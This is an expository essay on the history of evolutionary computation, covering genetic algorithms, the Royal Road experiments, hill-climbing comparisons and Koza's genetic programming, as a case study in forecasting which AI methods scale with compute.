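# What the rise and stall of evolutionary computation teaches about forecasting which AI methods scale

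## What evolutionary computation is, and what it means for a method to scale

Evolutionary computation is a family of methods that search for good solutions by imitating natural selection. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. The candidates can be almost anything a computer can store and score, such as the shape of an antenna, a factory schedule, a short program, or the settings of a neural network (a set of connected numerical units that turns inputs such as images into outputs such as labels). Computer scientists began experimenting with the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, and by the 1990s the field had its own textbooks and conferences.

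Some researchers hoped evolutionary computation would produce artificial intelligence as well as better schedules. Mitchell (1996), in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, presented it and neural networks as two examples of a "bottom-up" approach to AI, in which people write only very simple rules and intelligence emerges from the interaction of those rules on a massive scale. Neural networks later became the basis of the leading AI systems and evolutionary computation did not, although its advocates also expected it to improve with faster computers. Comparing the two is therefore a good test of how well people can predict which methods will benefit from more computing power.

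### One generation by hand

The loop is easiest to see in the genetic algorithm, which searches over strings of fixed length. Mitchell works through one generation on the toy problem of finding an eight-bit string with as many ones as possible, where the arithmetic is easy to check. The fitness function counts the ones in each string, and the program uses this score to decide which strings to keep and copy. The run starts from four random strings.

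| String | Bits | Fitness | Expected selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00000110 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | 11101110 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 00100000 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | 00110100 | 3 | 1 |

The average fitness is 3. The first step is selection, in which the number of times each string is expected to be chosen as a parent is its fitness divided by the average. This is like spinning a roulette wheel on which each string has a slice proportional to its fitness. Four spins choose four parents, and in Mitchell's example they select B and D, then B and C. By chance, string A is not chosen, although it has twice the fitness of C.

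The next step, crossover, makes new candidates by combining parts of two existing ones. Each pair has a 70% chance of swapping the bits after a random point. B and D swap after the first bit and produce 10110100 (fitness 4) and 01101110 (fitness 5). B and C do not swap, so their offspring are copies.

The last step is mutation, which gives each bit a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping. In a population of 32 bits, a flip would occur about once in thirty generations, but the example includes two for illustration. The sixth bit of the first child flips, producing 10110000 with a fitness of 3, and the first bit of the copied B flips, producing 01101110 with a fitness of 5.

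The new population scores 3, 5, 1 and 5. The average has risen from 3 to 3.5, but the best string, the old B, is gone. Selection alone had raised the average to 4, because the four chosen parents held 16 ones between them. Crossover then moved ones between strings without creating any, and each mutation destroyed one, which lowered the average to 3.5. On this problem, crossover can help only by combining ones from two parents in one child. Researchers long disputed how often this helps on harder problems.

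Real runs are much larger. Mitchell gives 50 to 1,000 as the typical range for both string length and population size, and 50 to 500 or more generations per run. A run with 1,000 candidates and 500 generations requires half a million fitness evaluations. That is trivial if each evaluation just counts ones, but if each one simulates air flowing over a wing, the evaluations take up nearly all of the computation, and computing power becomes important.

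Eiben and Smith, in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, point out that only the fitness function and the way a string translates into a candidate solution depend on the problem. The rest of the loop can stay the same whether the problem is designing an antenna or building a timetable. They add that being able to run the loop on a problem doesn't guarantee that the search will be effective or efficient. One reason is visible in the toy example, where the program receives only a score of 3 and so has no information about which bits earned the score and which held it back.

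### The branches and where they came from

Alan Turing raised the idea of evolutionary search in a 1948 report on machine intelligence. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, recounts that Turing named three approaches: a search guided by logic, a "cultural search" that draws on stored knowledge, and a "genetical or evolutionary search" for a combination of genes with survival value. In 1950 Turing likened the experimenter's judgment of a learning machine to natural selection. Koza observes that Turing left out a population of candidates and any counterpart to sexual recombination. The 1948 report, which Langdon notes in a bibliography of genetic programming was published only after Turing's death, also introduced an early form of neural network, made of simple units that could be trained. *Unorganized machines and the brain* reconstructs one such network,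 which counts to ten and starts again.

Evolution strategies grew out of engineering. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel were students at the Technical University of Berlin, and the decisive experiment, in June 1964, concerned the shape of a jointed plate in turbulent air. The original method had only two rules, which Beyer and Schwefel (2002) give in *Evolution strategies*. The first was to change all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random. The second was to keep the new setting if it was no worse, and otherwise return to the old one. With one parent and one offspring, this is known in computer science as hill climbing. On the noisy plate, it beat both adjusting one variable at a time and a method that estimated the slope. Later versions use many offspring, and the kind that matters most for neural networks moves a central point, a long list of numbers, toward the random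 perturbations that scored best.

John Holland of the University of Michigan developed genetic algorithms in the 1960s and set out their theory in the 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. Holland's algorithm brought in the large population and made crossover central. Optimization was not the main purpose. *Adaptive Computation*, a memorial survey of Holland's work, describes the goal as a general theory of adaptation that would inform biology as much as computer science, and the practical successes as "just icing on the cake". (A fourth early school, the evolutionary programming of Lawrence Fogel and colleagues in the United States, evolved simple state machines by mutation alone.)

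Genetic programming applies the loop to computer programs, which can grow and shrink as they evolve. Several people tried this in the 1980s, but John Koza of Stanford University made it a field with a 1992 book. Its premise was that virtually every problem in artificial intelligence can be recast as a search for a computer program, and that genetic programming is a way to do that search. By 2010 Koza could list 76 results that met at least one of eight criteria for matching human work, such as equalling a patented invention.

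Neuroevolution uses evolutionary search to set a neural network's weights, its structure or both. Artificial life instead studies lifelike processes, including evolution, in software or hardware. Its experiments often have no external fitness function, so digital organisms survive if they copy themselves. A major goal of the field is open-ended evolution, which would keep producing new and more complex forms instead of levelling off.

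### Gradient descent and backpropagation

The rival way to improve a neural network also starts with a network that performs badly and a number that measures its error. A network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) put the number of weights in a typical system of that time at hundreds of millions. The gradient lists, for each weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight alone increased by a tiny amount. Gradient descent changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats, usually on a small batch of examples at a time.

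Backpropagation is the procedure that computes all those answers together. The smallest network that shows how it works has two weights. An input *x* passes through a weight *w* to give *h* = *wx*, and *h* passes through a weight *v* to give the output *y* = *vh*. Let *x* = 2, *w* = 1 and *v* = 2, so that *h* = 2 and *y* = 4, and suppose the correct output is 6. Define the error as *E* = ½(*y* − 6)², which here equals 2. Now work backward from the output:

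- The error changes with *y* at a rate of *y* − 6 = −2.
- Since *y* = *vh*, it changes with *v* at −2 × *h* = −4, and with *h* at −2 × *v* = −4.
- Since *h* = *wx*, it changes with *w* at −4 × *x* = −8.

Both weights should go up, and *w* should go up by more. A step of 0.05 times each rate gives *v* = 2.2 and *w* = 1.4. The output becomes 6.16 and the error drops from 2 to about 0.013.

The calculation for *w* reused the number already found for *h*, which reused the number found for *y*. In a network with many layers, this reuse lets a single backward sweep find the rate for every weight with only as much computation as a few evaluations of the network. A zeroth-order method, which uses only scores, has to infer a good direction from many trials.

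Gradient-based training works only when the steps from weights to error are reasonably smooth, because otherwise the rates of change it uses do not exist. A bit in a string or a bracket in a program cannot change by a tiny amount. Evolutionary search works in both cases, and Eiben and Smith count discontinuity and noise among the conditions in which it competes well, especially when the computing budget is large.

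Backpropagation also produces the pretrained models used in the most recent work on evolution. A pretrained model is a network that developers have trained on large amounts of data before adapting it to a task. In a language model, pretraining is the long first stage, in which the network's weights adjust to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing. The word once had a narrower meaning. LeCun and colleagues use it for a technique from around 2006 that prepared a network's layers on unlabelled data so that ordinary training could start from sensible weights, and they say it proved necessary only for small data sets.

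### What counts as scaling

In May 2015 *Nature* published reviews of neural networks and evolutionary computation. LeCun and colleagues predicted many more successes for neural networks because the method needs little engineering by hand and can easily take advantage of more computation and data. Eiben and Smith conceded that "evolution is a slow learner" but noted that rising computing power, together with the ease of running the method in parallel, would let more generations run in a practical amount of time. These two forecasts alone gave little reason to prefer one method to the other.

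More generations, however, are an input, and the forecast doesn't specify how much they improve the results. A method scales when more compute, data or size brings further gains that people can measure and predict. The evidence is a scaling curve, a measured relation between performance and one of those inputs. Suppose a system makes errors on 10% of test cases with one unit of compute, 9% with two units, 8.1% with four and 7.3% with eight. Each doubling removes a tenth of the errors, so *E*(*C*) = 10 × *C*^(−0.152), where *C* is compute and *E* is the error in percent. The formula predicts an error of about 6.6% at sixteen units. If the measured error is 7.2%, the people funding the next run learn before paying for it that errors are falling more slowly than the formula predicted.

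Improving with more compute isn't enough to show that a method scales, because even random guessing does that. A program that draws eight-bit strings at random will hit 11111111 once in 256 tries on average, and a faster computer will get there sooner. With 100 bits, the odds on each try are about one in 10³⁰, and no realistic increase in speed would help. So whether a method scales also depends on how quickly the compute it needs grows with the size of the problem.

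The Berlin group faced this question almost from the start. For Schwefel's 1965 diploma thesis, his adviser, Rudolf Wille, asked him to determine whether the evolution strategy was better than classical methods when there are many variables (*A Time Travel to the Early Theory of Evolution Strategies* gives the full assignment). Rechenberg gave part of an answer in a 1971 dissertation. Beyer and Schwefel report that, on two simple test functions, the expected progress per step was inversely proportional to the number of variables. Ten times as many variables would therefore require about ten times as many steps for the same progress. That is manageable with a dozen variables but looks crippling with hundreds of millions of weights. The functions were idealized, though, and the algorithm had one parent and one offspring, so the result gave reason to doubt that evolution could train large networks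 but fell well short of proving that it could not.

### Stalls in results, funding and influence

A method's results stall when the returns to added compute flatten, or when nobody measures them, while a rival's returns continue. People also say a method has stalled when it loses its funding or when other researchers stop building on it. These three kinds of stall do not always happen together.

A forecaster who judged genetic programming and neural networks by the level of research activity would have misread both. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software* (Yampolskiy, 2018) found more than 10,000 entries in genetic programming's bibliography, but no case in which anyone had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. "Non-trivial" meant only that an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write the program. According to LeCun and colleagues, machine-learning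 researchers had largely abandoned neural networks by the late 1990s, yet convolutional networks, a type suited to images, achieved many practical successes during the years of neglect.

Funding, including machine time, makes the other two harder to interpret, because a method that nobody can afford to run at a large size will show no gains at that size. Schwefel's versions with many offspring suited a parallel computer that could score all the offspring at once. According to Beyer and Schwefel, hardly any expert in the 1970s expected such machines to be on the market before the end of the century. Beyer and Schwefel also attribute the neglect of the most flexible kinds of mutation partly to the shortage of computing power. The lack of large successes from that period is therefore weak evidence against the method.

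Engineers still use evolutionary methods widely for optimization, but the methods' standing as a route to general AI, meaning systems with abilities as broad as a person's, has stalled. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, already listed circuit layout and factory scheduling among the applications, and an antenna that NASA evolved for its ST5 spacecraft became the first computer-evolved hardware in space. Part of the methods' appeal is convenience. Eiben and Smith repeat a saying that an evolutionary algorithm is "the second best solver for any problem." A purpose-built method will often beat it, but may take years to build.

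Even here, the effect of more compute was unclear. Eiben and Smith describe a systematic comparison on artificial test problems in which classical methods won when the program could evaluate only a few candidates, but an advanced evolution strategy overtook them as the number of evaluations grew. They also cite a book by Thomas Bäck and colleagues, which draws on years of industrial work and concludes nearly the reverse, that evolution strategies are most useful when very few evaluations are possible.

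## Genetic algorithms and the Royal Road experiments

Experience with evolution strategies left it unclear how much extra computing would help, but genetic algorithms came with a theory that gave a specific reason to expect crossover to beat simpler kinds of search. John Holland set out the theory in 1975, and David Goldberg popularized it in a 1989 textbook. In the early 1990s, Holland helped test the theory on a problem designed to suit it.

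### The schema theorem and the building-block hypothesis

A schema is a pattern of 0s, 1s and asterisks, where an asterisk matches either bit. The schema `111*****` describes every eight-bit string that starts with three ones. Each eight-bit string matches 256 schemas, because each of its bits can be kept or replaced by an asterisk. Scoring one string therefore gives a little information about 256 patterns at once, which Holland called implicit parallelism.

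The schema theorem gives a lower bound on how many strings will match a schema in the next generation. Tom Mitchell, whose 1997 textbook *Machine Learning* is not to be confused with Melanie Mitchell's introduction to genetic algorithms, explains each term. In slightly simpler notation, the bound is:

*E* ≥ *m* × (*f* / *F*) × (1 − *c* × *d* / (*L* − 1)) × (1 − *q*)^*o*

- *E* is the expected number of matching strings in the next generation, and *m* is the number now.
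- *f* is the average fitness of the matching strings, and *F* is the average fitness of the whole population.
- *c* is the probability that a string undergoes crossover, *d* is the distance between the schema's outermost fixed bits, and *L* is the length of the string.
- *q* is the probability that mutation flips a given bit, and *o* is the number of fixed bits.

The ratio *f*/*F* is the effect of selection, and the last two factors allow for damage by crossover and mutation. In the earlier example generation, only string B matches `111*****`. Its fitness is twice the average, so selection alone would give two copies. With a 70% crossover rate, the crossover factor is 1 − 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.8. Mutation hardly matters, so the bound is about 1.6 copies. B is also the only match for `1*****1*`, but the fixed bits there are six places apart, which lowers the crossover factor to 0.4 and the bound to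 0.8. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee growth for this pattern.

The schema theorem proves that short patterns with few fixed bits tend to spread while they score above average. It does not explain where better patterns come from, and it includes crossover only as a source of damage. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland pointed out this gap themselves in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (1992).

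The building-block hypothesis is the conjecture that crossover joins short, fit schemas into longer and fitter ones, which then combine in turn. If so, a population could work on many parts of a problem at once and assemble the results, while a hill climber would have to find everything along a single path. Mitchell and colleagues used the term "folk theorem" for the resulting belief that genetic algorithms beat hill climbers on a wide range of hard problems. They wrote that users of genetic algorithms generally took the building-block hypothesis as "an article of faith".

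In his textbook, Goldberg cited the record of applications as support for the hypothesis, writing that it "has held up in many different problem domains". Burjorjee (2007), in *Towards a Sound Theory of Adaptation for the Simple Genetic Algorithm*, objects that an algorithm's success does not show that it succeeded for the proposed reason. Burjorjee also finds the lack of experimental support in Holland's 1975 book conspicuous, since a simple test would have needed little computing.

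### A problem built for crossover

Mitchell and colleagues finally reported the test in a paper submitted to a conference in Paris in December 1991. They called their test problems Royal Road functions because the fitness function was supposed to lay out an easy route for a genetic algorithm. The simplest, R1, uses strings of 64 bits divided into eight blocks of eight. A string earns 8 points for each block that is all ones and nothing for an incomplete block, so the maximum score is 64.

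The Paris experiments used a version with bonuses for completing neighbouring blocks together, and the results at first seemed to support the prediction. With a population of 128, the genetic algorithm took an average of 590 generations to find the best string, or 1,022 without crossover. The hill climber never found it in 50 runs of 256,000 evaluations each, and its highest score was 38% of the maximum.

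The following July, Forrest and Mitchell presented *Relative Building-Block Fitness and the Building Block Hypothesis* (1992) at a workshop in Vail, Colorado. The paper reported a comparison with three other versions of hill climbing. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest then repeated the comparison on R1 in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, running each method 200 times.

| Method | Average evaluations to find the best string |
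|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climbing | Not found within 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill climbing | Not found within 256,000 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 |

The winner, random-mutation hill climbing, which the physicist Richard Palmer had suggested, flips one random bit and keeps the change unless the score falls. Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Fitness Landscapes* that the other two move only when the score rises. On R1 that is a severe handicap. A block with five ones scores zero, and so does a block with six, so a climber that requires a higher score usually has no move available. Random-mutation hill climbing accepts ties, so it can wander among equally good strings until a block fills up by chance.

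Evaluation counts don't reflect how easily a population can be run in parallel. If the population was again 128, a machine with 128 processors could do the genetic algorithm's 61,334 evaluations in about 480 rounds, while a single hill climber would need 6,179 consecutive steps. But the same machine could also run 128 hill climbers and stop when the fastest one finished, so a parallel comparison would need to use the fastest climber's time.

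### Hitchhiking

Mitchell and colleagues traced much of the genetic algorithm's trouble to what they called hitchhiking. Suppose one string has completed the first two blocks and another has completed only the last. On R1 they score 16 and 8, so selection makes about twice as many copies of the first. Those copies also carry its zeros in the other six blocks. If the copies take over the population, the completed last block disappears, and the algorithm has to find it again.

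Crossover cannot repair this, because swapping segments between near-identical parents changes almost nothing. A population of 128 such strings can be little better than a single string. Zeros next to a completed block are especially hard to remove, since a random cut rarely falls between them and the block.

The Paris experiments had already shown the effect. Removing the bonuses for neighbouring blocks cut the average time from 590 generations to 427, although Mitchell and colleagues had expected those bonuses to act as stepping stones. With the bonuses, a string with two neighbouring complete blocks scored 32, against 8 for a string with one, and its descendants often crowded out the rest. Plots of individual runs showed other completed blocks becoming rarer as this happened, and sometimes disappearing.

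### The expected times

The hill climber's result has a fairly simple explanation. Let *N* be the number of blocks and *K* the number of bits in each. When the string is a single block, filling it with ones takes slightly more than 2^*K* evaluations on average, or 301.2 when *K* is 8. When *N* is 8, any of the blocks can fill first, and the first one still takes about 301 evaluations on average.

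After that, one mutation in eight hits the completed block and is wasted, because it lowers the score and the climber rejects it. The second block therefore takes 301.2 × 8/7, or about 344 evaluations. The waste grows with each completed block, until the last takes 301.2 × 8, or about 2,410. Adding all eight gives:

301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 6,549

The measured average was 6,179. In general, the time is roughly 2^*K* × *N* × (ln *N* + 0.577).

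Mitchell and colleagues analyzed an "idealized genetic algorithm" to find out how fast crossover could be. It generates a new random string at every step. When a string contains a block the search has not yet found, the algorithm copies that block into a saved string. The chance that a random string contains a particular block is *p* = 1/2^*K*, so the chance of having found all *N* blocks by step *t* is (1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*N*. The expected time is about 2^*K* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*). For R1, this is 256 × 2.72, or about 700 evaluations, which is roughly nine times faster than the hill climber and almost ninety times faster than the real genetic algorithm.

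The idealized algorithm is faster because every new string tests all eight blocks, whereas a single mutation tests only one. It also has an unfair advantage, because its design relies on advance knowledge of which blocks matter. According to the analysis, it is faster than hill climbing by a factor of about *N*, so its advantage should grow with the number of blocks. Both algorithms' running times also contain a factor of 2^*K*, so each extra bit per block roughly doubles the work, and blocks of 30 bits would require more than a billion evaluations even for the idealized algorithm.

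### Getting closer to the ideal

Mitchell and colleagues listed what a real genetic algorithm would need to approach that speed:

- The population must be large enough, selection slow enough and mutation frequent enough that no position holds the same bit in nearly every string.
- Selection must still be strong enough to preserve completed blocks.
- Crossover must bring two completed blocks together quickly, compared with the time it takes to find them.
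- The string must contain enough blocks for a factor of *N* to matter.

These requirements pull against each other. Frequent mutation keeps the population varied, for instance, but also breaks completed blocks.

The team then changed the problem to make a balance easier to achieve. One new function, R3, put 24 irrelevant bits between blocks and gave only a small, fixed reward for reaching each level of combination. With a population of 2,000, hitchhiking fell sharply, and every block survived somewhere in the population throughout each run. Another, R4, kept the small rewards but removed the irrelevant bits and doubled the size to 128 bits in sixteen blocks. Over 37 runs, the genetic algorithm and the hill climber took about the same time to complete one block. The genetic algorithm reached neighbouring pairs and groups of four much faster, and it reached groups of four about twice as often.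 Neither method completed a group of eight within a million evaluations.

This gave the analysis some support, though the new scoring also handicapped the hill climber. On R4, two complete blocks score no higher than one block unless they form an adjacent pair in the scoring hierarchy. The climber can therefore lose one of two unpaired blocks without lowering its score, while a population can hold spare copies. Mitchell and colleagues described the results as preliminary.

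### Where crossover does help

R1 is unusually easy to break into parts, because each block adds to the score regardless of the others. A method that improves one part at a time should therefore have little trouble with it. Mitchell and colleagues said that their landscapes were not meant as realistic applications, and defended them as places to study the algorithm in detail. Results from one such landscape could refute the claim that building blocks are enough to give crossover an advantage, but could not show how often crossover helps on circuits, schedules or programs.

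The 1992 paper had proposed a fairer kind of obstacle, in which low scores surround the best solution. In its four-bit example, 1100 and 0011 each score 5, 1110 scores −11, and 1111 scores 9. Crossover can combine the first two strings to produce 1111 directly. A hill climber was supposed to get stuck, but 1101 also scores 5, so a climber that accepts ties can go from 1100 to 1101 to 1111. The example is tiny, and harder ones exist, but it contains the same oversight that made the Royal Road prediction wrong.

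Theorists later proved that crossover beats mutation on several families of problems, most of them artificial. Sudholt (2014), in *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms*, lists these and adds a result for a very simple problem, finding the string with the most ones. A broad class of genetic algorithms with crossover solves it at least twice as fast as any evolutionary algorithm that uses only standard mutation. For long strings of *n* bits, the main term in the expected number of evaluations falls from *e* × *n* ln *n* to half that, or from about 18,800 to about 9,400 for 1,000 bits.

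The proof also shows how crossover helps. A mutation that corrects one bit and spoils another leaves the score unchanged. A hill climber can keep only one of the two strings, but a population can keep both, and crossover can later combine their correct bits. In experiments on a Royal Road function with 1,000 bits in blocks of five, Sudholt's genetic algorithm also beat a mutation-only hill climber, except at very low mutation rates.

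That reverses the 1992 result, but with a very different algorithm. Sudholt's has a population of two, always keeps the best strings and discards duplicates first. The traditional simple genetic algorithm replaces its whole population each generation and selects by roulette wheel. If its population is small relative to the string, it can need exponential time even to maximize the number of ones, because its strings soon have similar scores and roulette-wheel selection then hardly favours the better ones. Mitchell and colleagues had rescaled their scores, which reduces this problem. Sudholt's gain is also smaller than the idealized algorithm suggested. With 200 blocks the ideal factor would be about 200, but Sudholt found an advantage slightly smaller than the one for maximizing ones. Benjamin Doerr, Carola Doerr and Franziska Ebel designed an algorithm whose advantage in maximizing ones grows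 with the length of the string, but it grows slowly, and the algorithm departs further from the standard method.

### How the rest of AI received the method

Machine-learning researchers treated genetic algorithms with respect in the 1990s. Tom Mitchell devoted a chapter to them and to genetic programming, and listed among the reasons for their popularity that they are easy to run in parallel and benefit from cheaper hardware. He also suggested that they are less likely than gradient descent to get stuck in local minima, where every small change increases the error.

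GABIL, a system that used a genetic algorithm to learn classification rules, averaged 92.1% accuracy on twelve artificial problems. That was near the low end of the range for the non-evolutionary systems it was compared with, which ran from 91.2% to 96.6%. Its designers raised the figure to 95.2% by adding two operations of a kind common in those systems. Mitchell describes the schema theorem as perhaps the most widely cited account of how a population evolves, but calls it incomplete because it leaves out the benefits of crossover and mutation.

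Others wanted tougher comparisons. Juels and Wattenberg, in *Stochastic Hillclimbing as a Baseline Method for Evaluating Genetic Algorithms*, took the question beyond toy landscapes at the 1995 NIPS conference, a leading venue for neural-network research. One of their tests was job-shop scheduling, in which a program must fit a set of jobs onto shared machines and finish as early as possible. They compared a published genetic algorithm with a hill climber, giving each 150,000 evaluations per run, and then wrote a new genetic algorithm that borrowed the hill climber's way of representing a schedule. (They also beat a version of Koza's genetic programming with a hill climber.)

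| Method | Average finish time, 10 jobs on 10 machines | Average finish time, 20 jobs on 5 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Published genetic algorithm | 977 | 1,215 |
| Hill climber | 966 | 1,205 |
| New genetic algorithm | 956 | 1,193 |
| Best known schedule | 930 | 1,165 |

The hill climber beat the published algorithm by about 1%, and the new genetic algorithm beat the hill climber by about the same amount. Changing the representation therefore helped at least as much as adding a population and crossover. Juels and Wattenberg recommended trying a hill climber early, both as a check and as a source of ideas, but they did not tell designers to abandon genetic algorithms.

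Burjorjee thought in 2007 that machine-learning researchers had taken little interest in genetic algorithms because the field had never identified a useful class of problems on which the algorithms work reliably. Mathematical optimization offered such classes, and methods with guarantees. The name may have attracted more attention than the results did. Cosma Shalizi, an admirer of Holland's book, wrote in the online notebook *Evolutionary computation* that under a dull name like "stochastic combinatory optimization" nobody would "babble about it at all". According to Alex's study notes, *Evolutionary Algorithms (Russell Norvig)*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in a later edition of their standard AI textbook that it is "not clear" how much of the appeal comes from better performance and how much from the metaphor of evolution.

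Researchers kept using the building block hypothesis after the Royal Road experiments failed to support it. *Potholes on the Royal Road* (Belding, 2001) described it as still controversial and still used to justify claims. Burjorjee argues that researchers had quietly stopped treating it as a description of what genetic algorithms do and begun treating it as a standard they should meet, and had invented several new algorithms to meet it.

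### What a forecaster could have concluded in 1993

The particular reason for expecting a population with crossover to do better than hill climbing had failed on a problem that its own supporters designed to show it working. A forecaster who had relied on that reason should have become much less confident. The result was poor evidence against evolutionary search in general, because random-mutation hill climbing is itself close to the Berlin group's original evolution strategy.

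Giving up on genetic algorithms altogether would have gone too far, since they had solved practical problems before anyone tested the explanation for why they worked. But without that explanation, those successes were harder to extrapolate. Nobody could say whether a genetic algorithm that had worked on one schedule or circuit would work on one ten times larger.

The genetic algorithm appeared to be far ahead in December 1991 but was behind by July 1992, because someone had suggested a different hill climber. After that reversal, a forecaster could reasonably have discounted every other published victory over a single weak rival. The test was cheap and didn't need a supercomputer, yet it came sixteen years after Holland's book. Mitchell and colleagues credited a Santa Fe Institute program and a grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation in their 1993 working paper.

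The best reason for continued optimism was the prediction that the genetic algorithm's advantage over hill climbing would grow with the number of blocks. Mitchell and colleagues had gone from eight blocks to sixteen, but they had also changed the scoring and the crossover method, so their results do not isolate the effect of adding blocks. A direct test would have tried 8, 16, 32 and 64 blocks with everything else fixed. By their formulas, the hill climber would need about 91,000 evaluations for 64 blocks and the idealized genetic algorithm about 1,200. If the real genetic algorithm had fallen further behind as the number of blocks grew, there would have been no reason to expect faster computers to help it catch up.

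## Koza's genetic programming and its forecast from Moore's law

From 1987 to 2002, John Koza and colleagues ran genetic programming on five computers, each much faster than the one before, and recorded what they achieved on each. Speed increased 13,900-fold from the first machine to the last, so the record should show how faster hardware affected the results of an evolutionary method. In 2010 Koza used this record to forecast that genetic programming would produce more results, and more complex ones, as Moore's law continued. He took the law to mean that available computing power doubles about every 18 months.

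### Breeding programs

Koza's early programs were expressions in the programming language Lisp. Each is a tree, with operations such as AND and OR at its branching points and inputs at its tips. Crossover picks a random branch from each of two parent programs and swaps the two branches.

Suppose the program has to work as a switch with three one-bit inputs. When *a* is 0 it should output *d0*, and when *a* is 1 it should output *d1*. The fitness function counts how many of the eight possible inputs the program gets right. Two parents might be:

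| Program | Correct out of 8 |
|---|---|
| (OR (AND a d1) d0) | 7 |
| (AND (NOT a) d0) | 6 |

If crossover swaps the final *d0* of the first program for the whole of the second, one child is (OR (AND a d1) (AND (NOT a) d0)), which scores 8, and the other is *d0*, which scores 6. The first parent has five branches and the second has four, counting each whole tree and each tip, so this swap has a one in twenty chance. None of the other nineteen possible swaps produces a correct program.

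A larger version, the 11-multiplexer, was one of Koza's standard demonstrations. Three address bits choose which of eight data bits the program should output, and the fitness function tests each program on all 2,048 possible inputs. According to Juels and Wattenberg, Koza used a population of 4,000 programs with crossover and no mutation.

### The dispute over hill climbing

In his 1992 book, Koza showed that genetic programming was more efficient on a Boolean circuit synthesis problem than generating programs at random and testing them, which is a weak baseline. Lang (1995), in *Hill Climbing Beats Genetic Search on a Boolean Circuit Synthesis Problem of Koza's*, found that hill climbing was more efficient than genetic programming on the same problem.

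Lang got the improved results by crossing the current best program with random expressions, whereas genetic programming would have crossed it with other good programs. Lang suggested that, on this task, pieces of good programs might be no more useful than random ones when moved into other programs. If so, crossover was acting as a large random mutation, and the population was contributing little. On 11 July 1995, at the machine-learning conference in Tahoe City, California, Koza handed out a 24-page reply, *A Response to the ML-95 paper entitled "Hill climbing beats genetic search"*.

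Juels and Wattenberg reached a similar result on the 11-multiplexer that year. Their hill climber started with a program made of a single input, replaced one randomly chosen node at a time, and kept any change that didn't lower the score. They ran it 100 times and compared the results with 54 runs that Koza had published.

| Evaluations | Genetic programming runs that had succeeded | Hill-climbing runs that had succeeded |
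|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Not reported | 61% |
| 40,000 | 28% | 98% |
| 60,000 | 78% | 99% |
| 80,000 | 90% | 100% |

The hill climber needed 19,235 evaluations on average. Koza had reported an average of 46,667 for another set of 21 runs, which used a slightly different selection scheme. Juels and Wattenberg's partial explanation was that, with their way of changing programs, no Boolean formula has a strict local optimum, meaning a program that every available change makes worse. A climber that accepts ties can therefore always move to another program, as it could on the Royal Road functions.

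Boolean problems were therefore poor evidence for genetic programming, but the same explanation does not apply to problems with real traps. One such problem is another popular benchmark, in which an artificial ant has to follow the "Santa Fe trail". *Forced Evolution in Silico by Artificial Transposons and their Genetic Operators* (2009) cites work by Langdon and Poli, who found the ant problem hard for both hill climbers and genetic algorithms. Its landscape is full of false peaks and plateaus, and several methods did little better on it than the best random search.

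Genetic programming does sometimes outperform the alternatives. *A Systematic Evaluation of Evolving Highly Nonlinear Boolean Functions in Odd Sizes* (2024) compared it with two other ways of representing Boolean functions, each searched by several methods. Genetic programming gave the best results at all four problem sizes, and its lead grew with size, although at two sizes its lead over the runner-up was not statistically significant. A trend with problem size is much more useful to a forecaster than a win on one benchmark, but few comparisons in the 1990s were reliable enough to show such a trend.

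Researchers in the field themselves warned that genetic programming results were hard to verify and compare. In 1999 Daida, Ampy and colleagues, in *Challenges with Verification, Repeatability, and Meaningful Comparison in Genetic Programming*, used a supposedly new version of the method to find a formula that fits 50 data points. It succeeded in 219 of 600 runs, while the standard version succeeded in 3 of 600. Both versions were really the same program, and the only relevant difference was that one drew its random constants from between −1 and 1 and the other from between −1,000 and 1,000. More than a third of the papers at the 1998 genetic programming conference for which this setting mattered did not report it.

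Daida and colleagues counted about three quarters of that conference's papers as "assertive", meaning that researchers tested a technique they had proposed themselves. Researchers who surveyed software engineering papers from 1995 had put that field's share at 28% and considered even that too high. Koza's work was also hard to reproduce. Daida's group had set aside two months to reproduce a simulated wall-following robot, but Koza's code ran only on a discontinued Texas Instruments workstation, so they had to rebuild the experiment from published descriptions, with help from Koza's co-author James Rice.

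### Growing a circuit from a wire

Koza's best-known results came from electronics. A circuit has loops and junctions, so it does not fit neatly into a tree. Koza's group therefore evolved programs that build circuits, an approach called developmental genetic programming. (Gruau had used it in 1992 to grow neural networks from a single neuron.) Scoring one candidate takes four steps:

1. Start with an "embryo", a very simple circuit that often contains only one modifiable wire.
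2. Run the program tree. Its instructions insert components and set their values, split a wire into parts in series or in parallel, or connect distant points.
3. Convert the finished circuit into a netlist, the standard table of components and connections that circuit simulators read.
4. Simulate the circuit and measure how closely its behavior matches the specification.

Selection and crossover then act on the building programs.

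One of the first successes, in 1996, was a low-pass filter, which lets slow variations in a signal through and blocks fast ones. The specification set how evenly the circuit had to pass the slow variations and how strongly it had to block the fast ones. In generation 0, the best circuit had a single capacitor connecting the signal to ground. Capacitors conduct fast variations more easily than slow ones, so this one diverted a little of the fast variation to ground. By the end of the run, the best circuit was a ladder with seven rungs, each with a capacitor to ground and an inductor (a coil that impedes fast variations) in the signal's path. It met the specification and infringed George Campbell's 1917 patent.

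Koza explains that such runs start small because a circuit with several working parts needs all of them in the right places with compatible values, which random generation almost never produces. A single part that helps slightly gives evolution something to build on. The filter was a favorable problem because its score could improve as the ladder grew, whereas an incomplete block on the Royal Road functions added nothing to the score.

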